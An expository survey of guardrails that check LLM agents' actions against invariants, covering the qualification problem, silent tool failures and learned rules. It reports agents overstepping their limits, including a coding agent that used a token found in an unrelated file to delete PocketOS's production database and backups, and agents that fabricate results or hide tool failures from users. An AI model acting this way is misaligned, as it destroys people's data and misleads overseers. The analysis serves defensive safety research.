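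In the main experiment, an agent steered a simulated car around obstacles using text descriptions. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, a common type of safety classifier, that they had trained to predict whether the next step would end in a crash. Its warnings often came too late, and it barely improved the success rate even when paired with a recovery policy that drove well when it controlled the car all the time. LlamaGuard alone had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car can't do.

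When ReGuard itself chose every action, 77.3% of its drives reached the goal safely, compared with 85.2% for a controller that had exact information about the car's position. ReGuard's safety judgments were overconfident, identifying as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail. It had learned to predict quite accurately whether a perfect driver could still avoid a crash, but its own policy could not always recover where a perfect driver could. A guardrail should therefore judge an action by whether its own recovery policy can keep the car safe afterwards.

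ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm, so gaps in the simulator can cause the same problem as missing rules. If a simulated storage system doesn't model the loss of backups, ReGuard will learn that deleting backup volumes is harmless. The text describing a situation must also contain the relevant facts, since ReGuard gives the same verdict to two situations with the same description. And because the training uses one fixed definition of failure, a company that adds a new invariant may have to retrain the guardrail.

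### How well language models predict later steps

A general-purpose language model can also be used to predict an action's consequences, as *SafePred* (2026) does for agents that operate a computer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four recent models on digital workflows and household tasks. In the strictest setting, the guardrail blocked an action if the language model predicted a violation, and the agent had to propose another.

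The strict setting improved all four agents' compliance with safety rules in the digital workflows by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. In the household tasks, only one agent safely completed more tasks than it did without predictions, and the other three safely completed slightly to moderately fewer. The strict setting also used about 6.3 times as many tokens in the digital workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

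The improvement in compliance is weak evidence that the predictions were right. When Zhao and colleagues reversed every prediction, so that the guardrail blocked actions the model predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were dangerous, one agent's compliance score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, while its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule, so a compliance score means little without the completion score.

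Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately on recorded runs. Several models detected far fewer of the dangerous steps when they had to look beyond the current action. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most steps are harmless, so a model that predicts no danger is usually correct. Looking further ahead is harder because the model has to predict what the agent will do next as well as what each action will change.

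In a final experiment, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result, which removed nearly all the uncertainty about the next state. Yet the agent's compliance score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with the language model's predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. A perfect prediction of the next state would not protect the disk either, because at 90 GB, a test run of the next write would show 98 GB and pass the check.

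## Conditions for success that nobody listed

Actions sometimes fail to do even what their descriptions state, for reasons that nobody thought to write down. A stop command may not stop the job, and deleting a volume may not remove it. The predictions so far have mostly left out such failures.

McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals* develops the rowboat example from the first section into a puzzle about getting six people across a river. A solver suggests walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then suggests a helicopter. Even if the puzzle excludes both and specifies a sound boat with oars, the solver can object that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

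Another famous example is the potato in the tailpipe, which Ginsberg and Smith also credit to McCarthy. Turning the key starts a car only if there is gas in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact and no potato is blocking the tailpipe. Nobody checks all this before driving to work. Even checking would not guarantee that the car starts, because the tailpipe could become clogged while the driver walks from the back of the car to the front door, as Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem*.

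Ginsberg and Smith separate three difficulties:

1. The model's language may be unable to express a condition. A model with no fluent for the tailpipe can't represent the potato.
2. There may be too many conditions to write down.
3. There may be too many conditions to check before every action.

Their own method deals with the second and third difficulties and sets the first aside. McCarthy's proposal partly addresses the first by adding a general category to the model, "something wrong with the boat". After a failed crossing, a program can then record that something was wrong without knowing what. But the program can't use this category to foresee a sea monster.

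### Two problems with the same name

Researchers use "qualification problem" for two different tasks. Ginsberg and Smith mostly mean deriving hidden preconditions from state constraints, as in the earlier example of blocks that can't share a place. For the car, the constraint is that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, so a car with a potato in its tailpipe won't start. (The constraint doesn't rule out that the engine blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato would surely not stop the space shuttle.)

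In McCarthy's problem, a driver who hasn't looked at the tailpipe should expect the car to start, but should give up that expectation on seeing a potato in it. According to Thielscher, a plan is correct only if its derived preconditions provably hold, but the planner may assume that unlikely obstacles such as the potato are absent.

A guardrail has to do both tasks. A backup can't fit on a full disk, so the guardrail can derive a precondition about free space and check it. It can't do the same for an undiscovered bug in the backup program, so it has to either assume the program works or find evidence that it does.

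### Why fewer abnormalities can be the wrong answer

A natural way to formalize McCarthy's default is to assume no more abnormalities than the known facts require. Thielscher shows how this goes wrong with a robot that can move block A onto block B or glue A to the table. The robot can move A exactly when

the usual preconditions hold ∧ ¬Ab(A is movable) ∧ ¬Ab(the gripper works)

where Ab(p) means that p, which is normally true, is false for some unusual reason. Gluing also requires usable glue, and it makes A immovable.

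Suppose the robot has glue, both blocks are clear, and nothing suggests trouble. We would expect the gluing to work and a later attempt to move A to fail. This prediction contains one abnormality, the immovable block. If the glue is instead unusable for some unknown reason, the gluing fails and the robot can still move A afterwards. That prediction also contains exactly one abnormality, as do two others, one in which the gripper is broken and one in which A is stuck from the start.

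A program that only minimizes abnormalities has no basis for choosing the sensible prediction over the other minimal ones. If it accepts only what is true in all of these predictions, it can't conclude that any action is possible, so the robot does nothing.

The same thing could happen to a guardrail. Suppose an agent asks to revoke a password that the nightly backup program uses, and the invariant is that the program must be able to run. One prediction is that the revocation works and the program can't run, and the other is that the revocation inexplicably fails and the program can still run. A checker that computed only one prediction might compute the second and approve the request.

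Thielscher fixes this by asking what causes each abnormality. Abnormalities become fluents that are absent at the start by default and arise later only if something causes them. Gluing A makes it immovable, but nothing in the story makes the glue unusable, so only the sensible prediction remains. The fix depends on a solution to the ramification problem because A's immovability is an indirect effect of gluing it.

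Since abnormalities are fluents, inertia applies to them too. If the robot glues A down, moves other blocks and comes back, A is still stuck. The default also doesn't hide risks that the model contains. In another of Thielscher's examples, exposing glue to the air may or may not dry it out, so the robot can no longer count on the glue. Likewise, if a model includes the risk that upgrades sometimes break the backup program, a checker can't assume that backups still work after an upgrade.

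### Failures, misfires and accidents

In the cases so far, an abnormality has made an action impossible, which Thielscher calls a strong qualification. With a weak qualification, the action happens but doesn't have its usual effects. For example, the robot may lift a slippery block, which then falls onto the table before reaching its destination. An accident is a failure that doesn't normally recur, such as an ordinary block slipping once.

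| | Robot | Storage system |
|---|---|---|
| Strong qualification | the block is stuck to the table | the disk is read-only, so the backup can't start |
| Weak qualification | a slippery block leaves its place but never arrives | moving a backup erases the original but doesn't write the copy |
| Accident | the robot drops an ordinary block once | the connection fails once during a copy |

Weak qualifications are the most dangerous of these for an invariant check. If the agent plans to move backup B from volume V to volume W, the check passes because it predicts that B will be on W. If the move misfires, B ends up on neither volume.

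Kvarnström and Doherty point out that running an action despite a qualification can also set off unknown chains of events that continue after the action ends. A checker then can't guarantee any invariant that those events might affect.

Accidents and lasting faults require different responses. In Thielscher's system, a modeler can specify that one accident is more likely than a lasting fault, but that a lasting fault is more likely than two accidents in a row. A robot that drops a block therefore tries again, and after a second failure it concludes that the block can't be carried.

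*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested a cruder version of this policy, which sends every call twice and uses the second response. When a fault affected only the first call, agents using this version completed 60.4% of tasks, against 47.6% with the paper's more selective guardrail. It didn't help when faults were permanent. It also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, so it is a poor policy for actions that change something.

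Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, calls a failure "miraculous" if a reasoner still can't explain it after considering every abnormality in the model. Such failures are instances of Ginsberg and Smith's first difficulty, in which the model has no way to express the cause.

### A backup that wrote nothing

Suppose the agent in the storage example has learned that V holds the only backup, B. It decides to make a new backup, D, on volume W before deleting V. The backup command reports success, but it copied an empty folder because of a misspelled folder name.

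| After this step | Available backups, as predicted | Available backups, in reality |
|---|---|---|
| start | B | B |
| back up to W | B and D | B |
| delete V | D | none |

The check approves both steps because the invariant holds in every predicted state. The mistake is in the model, which predicts a repair that doesn't happen. Neither fix from the first section would help, because the model already contains the rule that deleting V destroys B, and the record of B's location is correct.

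A checker can safely assume that the deletion will succeed, because if it fails, the company still has V and its backup. It's dangerous to assume the same of the new backup, because the invariant depends on that backup. The checker should therefore assume that a harmful effect will happen, but count on a protective effect only after somebody has confirmed it.

In the checker's loop, this means adding a second successor state for the backup command, in which nothing has changed. The command still passes because B is available in both states. But when the agent asks to delete V, one possible current state has no other backup, so the check blocks the deletion until a new reading rules that state out.

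That reading has to show that the database can be restored from D. A catalog entry for D may exist even though D is empty, so the company would do better to restore the database from D on a test machine. The test also has to be recent, because another program could erase D afterwards.

A guardrail might allow a risky change because a later command can roll it back, but that command can also fail. Likewise, the backup plans from the previous section, such as stopping a job before the disk fills up, protect the invariant only if they work when the agent needs them.

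### How often tools fail silently

A silent failure is one that looks like a success to the program that made the call. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) found an example in a commercial service for searching people's job records. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies in a certain size range returned 28,417 results. Replacing "vp" with "vice_president" returned zero, and writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as with no size limit. The service reported success each time.

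Li and colleagues then altered 219 calls to services from 27 vendors in ways a language model plausibly might, for example by using a synonym. They excluded the calls that the services interpreted correctly. All 111 remaining calls produced an error where the published interface stated the allowed values in a form software can check, but 44 of 61 failed without one where only a written description stated them.

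The contrast is informative, but 44 of 61 is not an estimate for tools in general. The researchers deliberately altered the calls and tested only cheap, read-only services available through Monid, a company they are affiliated with. Monid's software produced 110 of the 111 errors before the calls reached a vendor. That result supports the explanation that software can reject a bad value only if the interface lists the good ones, but it doesn't show that the vendors' software is strict.

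Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to those services. Dip and colleagues sent plausible mistakes, such as a wrong filter name, to 15 public research databases. Eleven failed silently at least once, and one count was 691 times too large. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 manually confirmed silent failures in 15 scientific tools, mostly in the tools' interfaces or the software connecting them to the agent. The researchers were testing suspected faults, so these 91 cases don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

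Documentation can also be wrong when a call works as its programmer intended. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the tools' code. The tools came from 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models. About 9.9% of the descriptions didn't match the code, most often because they promised something the tool doesn't do. An effect model based on such a description would predict effects that never occur. A language model made the comparisons, so the percentage includes its mistakes. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the mismatches.

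Agents can miss a tool failure that produces no error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on multi-step tasks, inserting one fault into each task. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. Even 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an inserted fault. Telling one pair of models to check every result made no difference.

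Agents may also hide a failure from their users. In Li and colleagues' tests, a silent failure left 94 runs with an empty result. The agent tried a different value in 11 of them and never found the right one. In 41% of the 94 runs, it told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools ended in a confident fabrication.

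These experiments mostly concern requests for information. Kraishan's false values, for instance, changed only what the agent saw, and the underlying action still worked. The experiments therefore don't measure how often a backup command reports success without writing anything, but they show that a success message is weak evidence and that an agent can't be relied on to question it.

### Assuming normality or denying by default

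A checker that lacks evidence can either assume that nothing unusual is wrong or refuse the action. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980, online version 1996) describes a similar choice for a planning program, which can carry out its plan immediately or first look for facts that might require changing it.

A checker that assumes normality keeps the agent useful but misses every failure that leaves no sign. Denying by default can stop legitimate work, as it did in LEANGUARD's read-only test. *LeaseGuard* (2026), which protects running processes from agents' commands, also denies by default, blocking unknown operations and any action whose target it can't identify.

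The evidence a check needs is often missing. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined 400 servers drawn at random from a registry of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of their tools lacked optional safety annotations. A guardrail that required these annotations would refuse most of the tools. The tools it accepted could still be unsafe, because an annotation can be as wrong as a description.

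Dip and colleagues measured the trade-off with a guardrail that looks for evidence before it refuses. It intercepts a tool's result and sends extra queries to test whether the result can be right. If N is the number of records the tool reports, then

N(human and blood) + N(human and not blood) = N(human)

must hold for a database of samples in which every sample is clearly one or the other. If the tool ignores the blood filter and there are 100 human samples, the left side is 200 and the right side is 100. The guardrail then repeats the call once, and if the test fails again, it withholds the number from the agent.

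When tools returned wrong counts, seven open-weight models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of runs without the guardrail and 1.7% with it. With only a warning, the figure was 70.1%, because the agents usually reported the number anyway. But the guardrail rarely recovered the right number. If a quarter of all calls were faulty, agents without the guardrail would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. Agents with it would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong.

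The method also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six kinds of fault that the researchers added after finishing the design, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. For actions that change data, the researchers suggest reading the data back to see whether the change is there, but they didn't try it. The backup needs this kind of test.

A checker could try to avoid the choice by estimating how likely each obstacle is. McCarthy doubts that probabilities can replace a default, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of a sea monster, let alone estimate its probability. This objection is weaker for a backup command that a company runs every night, since the company can count how often it fails. But the company will undercount failures if nobody tests whether the backups reported as successful contain anything.

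No checker can deny an action for every missing piece of evidence, because there is always something else that could be checked. Even Sankar and colleagues' system doesn't check facts that no rule mentions. In practice, a checker that denies by default requires evidence only for a list of conditions and assumes that everything else is normal. The most useful conditions to list are the ones that an irreversible action depends on, such as having a tested second backup before deleting the first.

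## Effects outside the modeled state

A checker can require evidence only for conditions that its model can express. Agents also affect things outside the model, especially in an open environment such as a company's network or the internet. The model may lack a fluent or a rule, or an effect may depend on what other people decide.

If a model lacks a fluent, it cannot record the corresponding fact. For example, a model might record which volumes exist but not which serve paying customers. It would then represent a test volume and a live one identically, so a check would have to return the same result for deleting either.

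When a rule is missing, the model contains the facts but not the dependency between them. This happened in the storage example when the checker's model recorded that backup B was on volume V but had no rule that deleting V would destroy B.

Other people's decisions are harder to handle because they may not follow a fixed rule that a check could encode. If an agent gives a customer a wrong answer, the customer might ignore it, ask again or cancel a contract, and might react differently tomorrow.

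### What a finite model can still guarantee

No finite model lists everything in an open environment, but a check can be reliable without a complete model. Let w be the real situation and m(w) the state that correctly describes it in the model's terms. Approval of an action a is reliable in w if

m(w′) is in Succ(m(w), a) for every situation w′ that a could really lead to.

The model's predictions must include every real outcome, as far as the model can describe it. Then, if the invariant holds in all the predicted states, it also holds in the state that actually results.

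A model can satisfy this condition and still omit most of the world. A storage model doesn't need to include the building's cooling system, for example. But if overheating could destroy a disk during a backup, the model needs a successor state in which the disk has failed, though it doesn't need to represent the cause.

A model that predicts every possible state after every action satisfies the condition, because it never leaves out a real outcome, but its check blocks every action. A useful model has to include all the real outcomes and exclude enough others for the agent to do its work.

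The condition also covers only the facts in the model, so a check can meet it while the agent destroys something that no fluent represents.

A guardrail can check for violations of the condition by reading the new state after each action and comparing it with the predicted states. If it matches none of them, either a rule is missing or a reading was wrong. This check is most useful on a test copy, where a surprise does little harm. A long run without surprises doesn't prove that the model is adequate, since the next action may depend on something that no earlier action touched.

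### The PocketOS deletion

All three gaps appeared on April 24, 2026, when the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS. This small company makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and customer records.

Two days later, the company's founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when a mismatch in login credentials stopped it. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a deletion request containing only the operation's name and the volume's ID. The volume belonged to the production environment, the live system that customers use. The deletion took nine seconds and also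 removed Railway's backups of the volume, which left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Crane reports that its instructions forbade destructive commands the user had not requested. But Railway's API allowed the call. Writing for the company, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API ran any operation for which the caller had a valid token.

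Which invariant would have stopped the deletion? Several would have, but each needs different knowledge.

| Invariant | Fact the checker needs | Rule the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The production database exists | which volume holds it | deleting a volume deletes the database on it |
| A recent copy of the data is usable | where each copy is | deleting a volume also deletes its backups |
| Rental businesses can look up their bookings | which businesses use the database | without the database, nobody can look up a booking |

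The invariant about the production database would have been enough, and its rule is obvious. The difficult part is making sure the model includes which environment a volume belongs to. Abdelwahab notes that a person knows the difference between production and staging even when Railway's interface treats them the same. If a modeler took the fluents directly from the contents of a deletion request, the model would have volume IDs but no fluent for their environment.

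The agent also seems not to have known whether the two environments shared the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence about the cause, but this one does identify the fact that a checker would have needed.

As in the storage example, checking the invariant about a usable copy also requires the rule about backups. That rule was public, listed among the caveats on Railway's *Backups* documentation page: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

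Other documentation could have led a modeler to write a false rule. Railway's page about volumes described a 48-hour period for undoing a deletion, but this applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains this to a customer who lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A modeler who read only that page might have written that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours. An invariant check requiring the data to be recoverable would then have approved the agent's request.

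The incident also shows that a fluent called "available" needs a definition. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. A copy was therefore available throughout, in the sense that it existed. For the rental businesses, a copy was available only if somebody could restore it on Saturday morning, when people were arriving to collect their cars and the businesses had no record of who they were.

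### How much of the harm a checker has to foresee

Crane spent that Saturday helping the rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new clients were missing from the restored database but remained in the payment system, which kept billing them. A modeler would be unlikely to write rules for all this in advance.

An invariant that prevents an early effect in a chain also prevents the harms that would follow from it, including those nobody has traced. If losing a database would cause a series of problems for a company's customers, a checker can prevent them by protecting the database, without modeling the problems themselves. This is a good reason to protect databases, backups and access rights even if the company's main concern is its customers. It doesn't help when an action affects customers by another route, such as an email telling them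 that their bookings are canceled.

The agent sent its request directly from a command line, which bypassed the protections Railway had built into its other interfaces. A guardrail that checked only the agent's approved tools would not have saved the database, even with a perfect model.

A restriction on the token could have stopped the deletion without any need to predict it. PocketOS had created the token to manage internet domain names, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane complains that Railway didn't let customers limit a token to certain operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, such as ones limited to a single project, but acknowledges that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. This only partly answers the complaint, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted in where they work, not in which operations they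 can perform.

Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions by programs, and Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays the deletion of backups too. A check that lacks the same rule could still approve the same request, but the customer would have two days to undo the deletion.

### Missing rules and wrong facts in other incidents

A missing rule may also have caused an incident in September 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. The problem was a Windows junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another folder's contents. The details are uncertain because the Reddit post behind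 the story no longer exists.

The collection of safety scripts cc-safe-setup lists a similar case, in which a junction inside a project led to the user's home directory and Claude deleted everything there. Both cases resemble Lin's example of two pointers to the same place in memory. A checker needs a list of junctions and the folders they lead to, and the rule that deleting files through a junction deletes them from the folder it leads to. The same rule covers every junction, and a program can find the junctions by scanning the disk.

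Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost the live system behind a course platform in early 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on Grigorev's blog alexeyondata, explains that an agent had run a command in Terraform, a program that can create or destroy a whole set of servers, networks and databases. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent was supposed to remove duplicates but removed the originals. The main problem was probably not a missing rule, because a checker with a correct rule for every Terraform command could still have approved this one if it relied on the same faulty information.

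Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery snapshots disappeared along with the database, which Grigorev eventually restored. Claude had advised against putting a second website on the same infrastructure as the course platform, but Grigorev decided that a separate setup wasn't worth the cost. The agent's general knowledge was enough to identify the risky arrangement, but it didn't prevent the mistaken deletion later. An independent record of what belongs to the live system would have helped more here than additional rules.

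### When the effect depends on somebody's decision

In a case at Meta, the agent's only action was to post a message. An engineer had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyze it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, citing reporting by The Information, says the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to unauthorized engineers. The exposure lasted over two hours according to ITPro and nearly two hours according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta confirmed that an incident took place and gave it its second-highest internal severity rating.

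Suppose the invariant is that only authorized employees can read user data. Posting a message doesn't change access rights, so a checker with a correct model of Meta's computers would allow it. The data became accessible only because somebody believed the message and acted on it.

A modeler could cautiously assume that a reader will follow the advice. If the checker can't verify that the advice is correct, it must then include a state in which following it exposes data. The check would block this message, but also most other technical advice. Estimating the probability that a reader will act on bad advice would avoid some of these refusals, but requires data on how people have responded to similar messages. Their responses may also change once a guardrail is in place, since an engineer might trust an answer more after it has passed a check.

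The company could instead check the employee's action. Changing an access setting has effects that a program can calculate, including who will be able to read the data afterwards. If people's changes go through the same check as agents' changes, it doesn't matter whether the bad idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. An effect that the agent could cause only through the employee's decision is then checked as a direct effect of the employee's action.

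Guardrails can intercept people's decisions only when people carry them out through systems the company controls. If a customer reads a mistaken message from a bank's agent and closes an account at a different bank, no guardrail at the first bank can block the closure. The company has to check the message instead, for example by comparing its claims with a database, and accept that it can't list all the ways people might react.

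### The dispute over complete models

Could somebody model enough of the world to prove that an AI system is safe? Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a research program for doing so with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

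An invariant check has simpler versions of all three. Its effect model is a world model, its invariant is a specification, and its test of a single action takes the place of a proof about all of the agent's behavior. The proposal also allows quantitative guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, so a proof about the physical world can be no better than the approximate model it uses. Dickson doubts that anyone can model physical and social systems well enough for strong guarantees. This doubt is most serious for harms that pass through living things or societies, such as a new disease or a financial panic. But the PocketOS deletion shows that the problem also arises when everything between the agent's request and the harm is software that people have written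 and documented. A proof based on a model that omitted the backup rule could have been free of errors and still wrong about what happened to the data.

One reply is that a guarantee needs a model only of the domain in which the system operates. This is convincing for a system with a fixed set of tools, because its designers can examine every effect of each tool, but the model is only as good as the access controls that keep the agent within that domain. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in staging, and a model limited to staging would not have included the production database's volume. The agent crossed into production as soon as it found a token that worked in both environments.

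Another reply is to make the model conservative, so that it predicts a range of possible outcomes instead of just one. This can satisfy the reliability condition described earlier even when nobody knows exactly what will happen. It works well for uncertainty about a known quantity, such as how much a job will write to a disk. It's less helpful for an unknown dependency, since a modeler who doesn't know that volumes contain their own backups has no reason to include the loss of the backups in the range. A model can cover such surprises by treating nearly any outcome as possible after every action, but then the check will block almost every action.

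Developers have since built systems that support the reply about bounded domains. LEANGUARD's machine-checked proof and precise policy correspond to a verifier and a specification. Its closest equivalent to a world model is the set of reviewed tool descriptions it used on DTap. Agent-Lock's world model is its map of the network. These systems provide strong guarantees about decisions in settings their designers control. They don't answer Dickson's objection about open environments, because their guarantees depend on the descriptions being good enough, which Dickson disputes.

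### Learning rules from demonstrations

People can't write rules for dependencies they haven't thought of, but a language model's training data covers far more systems than any one modeler has read about. Researchers were testing language models on indirect effects by 2024. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests reasoning about actions and planning. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%, and they couldn't reliably identify which actions were possible in a given state. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what a current model could contribute. They also measure how well a model reasons on its own, while a guardrail could use a language model only to suggest rules and leave the calculation to an ordinary program.

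In *OntoGuard*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) present a system that collects rules before the agent starts and then checks each proposed action against them. They tested it mainly on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation with 30 types of school science task, such as boiling a liquid or building a circuit.

The rules come from successful expert runs and from ConceptNet, a large public collection of everyday facts. A language model searches ConceptNet when an object has no rule yet.

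OntoGuard learns which actions have to come before others from the five actions before each occurrence of an action α. If another action β makes up a large enough share of those actions, the system adds the rule that β must precede α. In one task, for example, the agent must not open a bee hive until the plants have flowers for the bees to pollinate.

The weakness of this method is that it can treat experts' habits as requirements. If every expert happens to connect a circuit's wires in the same order, the system can treat that order as necessary. This probably happened in a task about electrical conductivity, where an agent without the guard completed 88% of the runs and the agent with OntoGuard completed only 78%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the guard blocked valid ways of wiring the circuit.

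To learn what actions change, OntoGuard compares the state S before an action with the state S′ after it. It defines the change as

Δ = S′ \ S

which is the set of facts in S′ that were not in S. This includes facts that appear but not facts that disappear. Suppose S contains "V exists", "B is on V" and "B is available", and that deleting V removes all three. Then Δ is empty, and the system learns nothing from the loss of the backup, unless the program that describes the states writes "B is missing" as a new fact. A guardrail that used this method to learn about harm would also need S \ S′, the set of facts that the action made false.

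Once it has its rules, OntoGuard approves an action if the history contains the required earlier actions and the current state meets the physical conditions. It therefore tests preconditions, like most of the guardrails described earlier, and doesn't compute the state the action would produce.

### What OntoGuard's error rates mean

Liu and colleagues tested the guard on 200 valid and 200 invalid actions and compared it with GPT-4 judging the same actions without the rules. They report 98.5% precision (the share of approved actions that were valid) and 84.5% recall (the share of valid actions that the guard approved). GPT-4 alone had 76.5% precision and 94.0% recall. These percentages correspond to roughly the following numbers of mistakes:

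| | Valid actions blocked | Invalid actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| OntoGuard | 31 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| GPT-4 alone | 12 of 200 | 58 of 200 |

Explicit rules therefore prevented most of the false approvals but also caused more false alarms. However, half of the actions in this test were invalid, which is unlikely in ordinary work. If only one action in a hundred were invalid and the error rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 proposals OntoGuard would approve about one invalid action and block about 1,530 valid ones. Around 94% of its refusals would be mistakes. GPT-4 alone would approve about 29 invalid actions and block about 590 valid ones.

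The main problem with this test of an invariant check is that it counted actions as invalid only if they had caused an error in the simulation or broken its physical rules, such as picking up a seed that doesn't exist. Stopping these actions saves the agent time, but the simulation would have rejected many of them anyway. The PocketOS deletion was valid by this definition, because the volume existed, the token worked and the command did what it was supposed to do. OntoGuard's 98.5% therefore doesn't measure how well learned rules catch harmful side effects.

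Liu and colleagues removed the expert runs in steps and measured the effect on four tasks. With general knowledge alone, the agent made no errors in 91% of runs, compared with 92% with all the expert data and 74% for an agent without the guard. But it completed only 57% of the tasks, compared with 86% with the expert data. Everyday facts about objects were enough to avoid most impossible actions, but the procedures for a particular task had to come from demonstrations.

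A company's storage system probably has the same division. A language model has learned that deleting a folder deletes the files in it, but it is less likely to have learned where a particular hosting provider keeps its backups, or that the same deletion can be undone through a website but not through a program. Expert runs would rarely reveal these details, because competent experts don't delete production databases.

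Errors are also more common in unfamiliar settings. On VirtualHome, a simulation of household chores, 94.8% of runs with OntoGuard finished without an error in familiar scenes, but only 74.2% did in new ones. Without OntoGuard, the rates were 87.3% and 38.7%, so the rules helped in both settings. Still, about a quarter of the runs with OntoGuard in new scenes had an error that the rules didn't prevent.

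### Using guesses that may be wrong

A learned world model, a program trained on examples to predict the next state, could replace written rules, but gaps in its training data can cause the same errors as missing rules. The learned predictors described earlier, including ReGuard, missed many dangers.

Even an unreliable predictor can improve a check if the checker uses it only to add possible outcomes. Let G(S, a) be a set of states that a language model suggests might follow from action a. The checker can then test the invariant in every state in

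Succ(S, a) ∪ G(S, a)

instead of in Succ(S, a) alone. The check requires the invariant to hold in all of these states, so a mistaken guess can cause a false alarm but never a false approval. The checker must still deny the action if Succ(S, a) is empty, because a harmless guess could otherwise hide a failed precondition.

A language model might suggest that deleting storage volume V could also remove its backups, B. The checker then adds a state in which B is gone and blocks the deletion until someone has read the provider's documentation or tried the deletion on a test volume. If the guess was right, a modeler can turn it into a permanent rule.

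Letting the language model remove outcomes or predict repairs would be much riskier. If a checker had used a model to predict whether the PocketOS deletion would affect anything outside staging, the model might have made the same wrong guess as the agent, especially if both were versions of Claude. Adding a guess directly to the causal rules calls for the same caution, because those rules can exclude outcomes as well as produce them.

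Suggested outcomes still have to use the state model's fluents. If a language model warns that people won't be able to collect their rental cars, but the state model has no fluent for this and no invariant depends on it, the warning can't change the verdict. A person would have to read it and decide whether the company's list of invariants is missing one.

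## Limiting every change instead of listing harms

An invariant protects only what its author thought to include. In the storage example, a checker with a complete model still allowed the loss of the company's tax records, because no invariant covered them. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit every change an agent makes. If an agent leaves nearly everything as it found it, it should also avoid most of the harms that nobody foresaw.

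### Don't disturb, and restore

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software robot that is told to bring disk usage below 90% and succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents. To prevent this, the paper introduces two kinds of constraint.

The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make C false. Let W₀ be the situation at the start and Wⱼ the situation after the plan's jth action. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step j and every instance of C (such as every particular file),

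if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

Unlike an invariant, dont-disturb(C) prohibits only new violations. If C means that a person's files are private and one file is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private. Such constraints can therefore never contradict each other. An agent can obey both dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) by leaving P at its present value, whereas no state satisfies both P and ¬P as invariants. A modeler who wrote both dont-disturb constraints for every fluent would forbid any change, even a temporary one.

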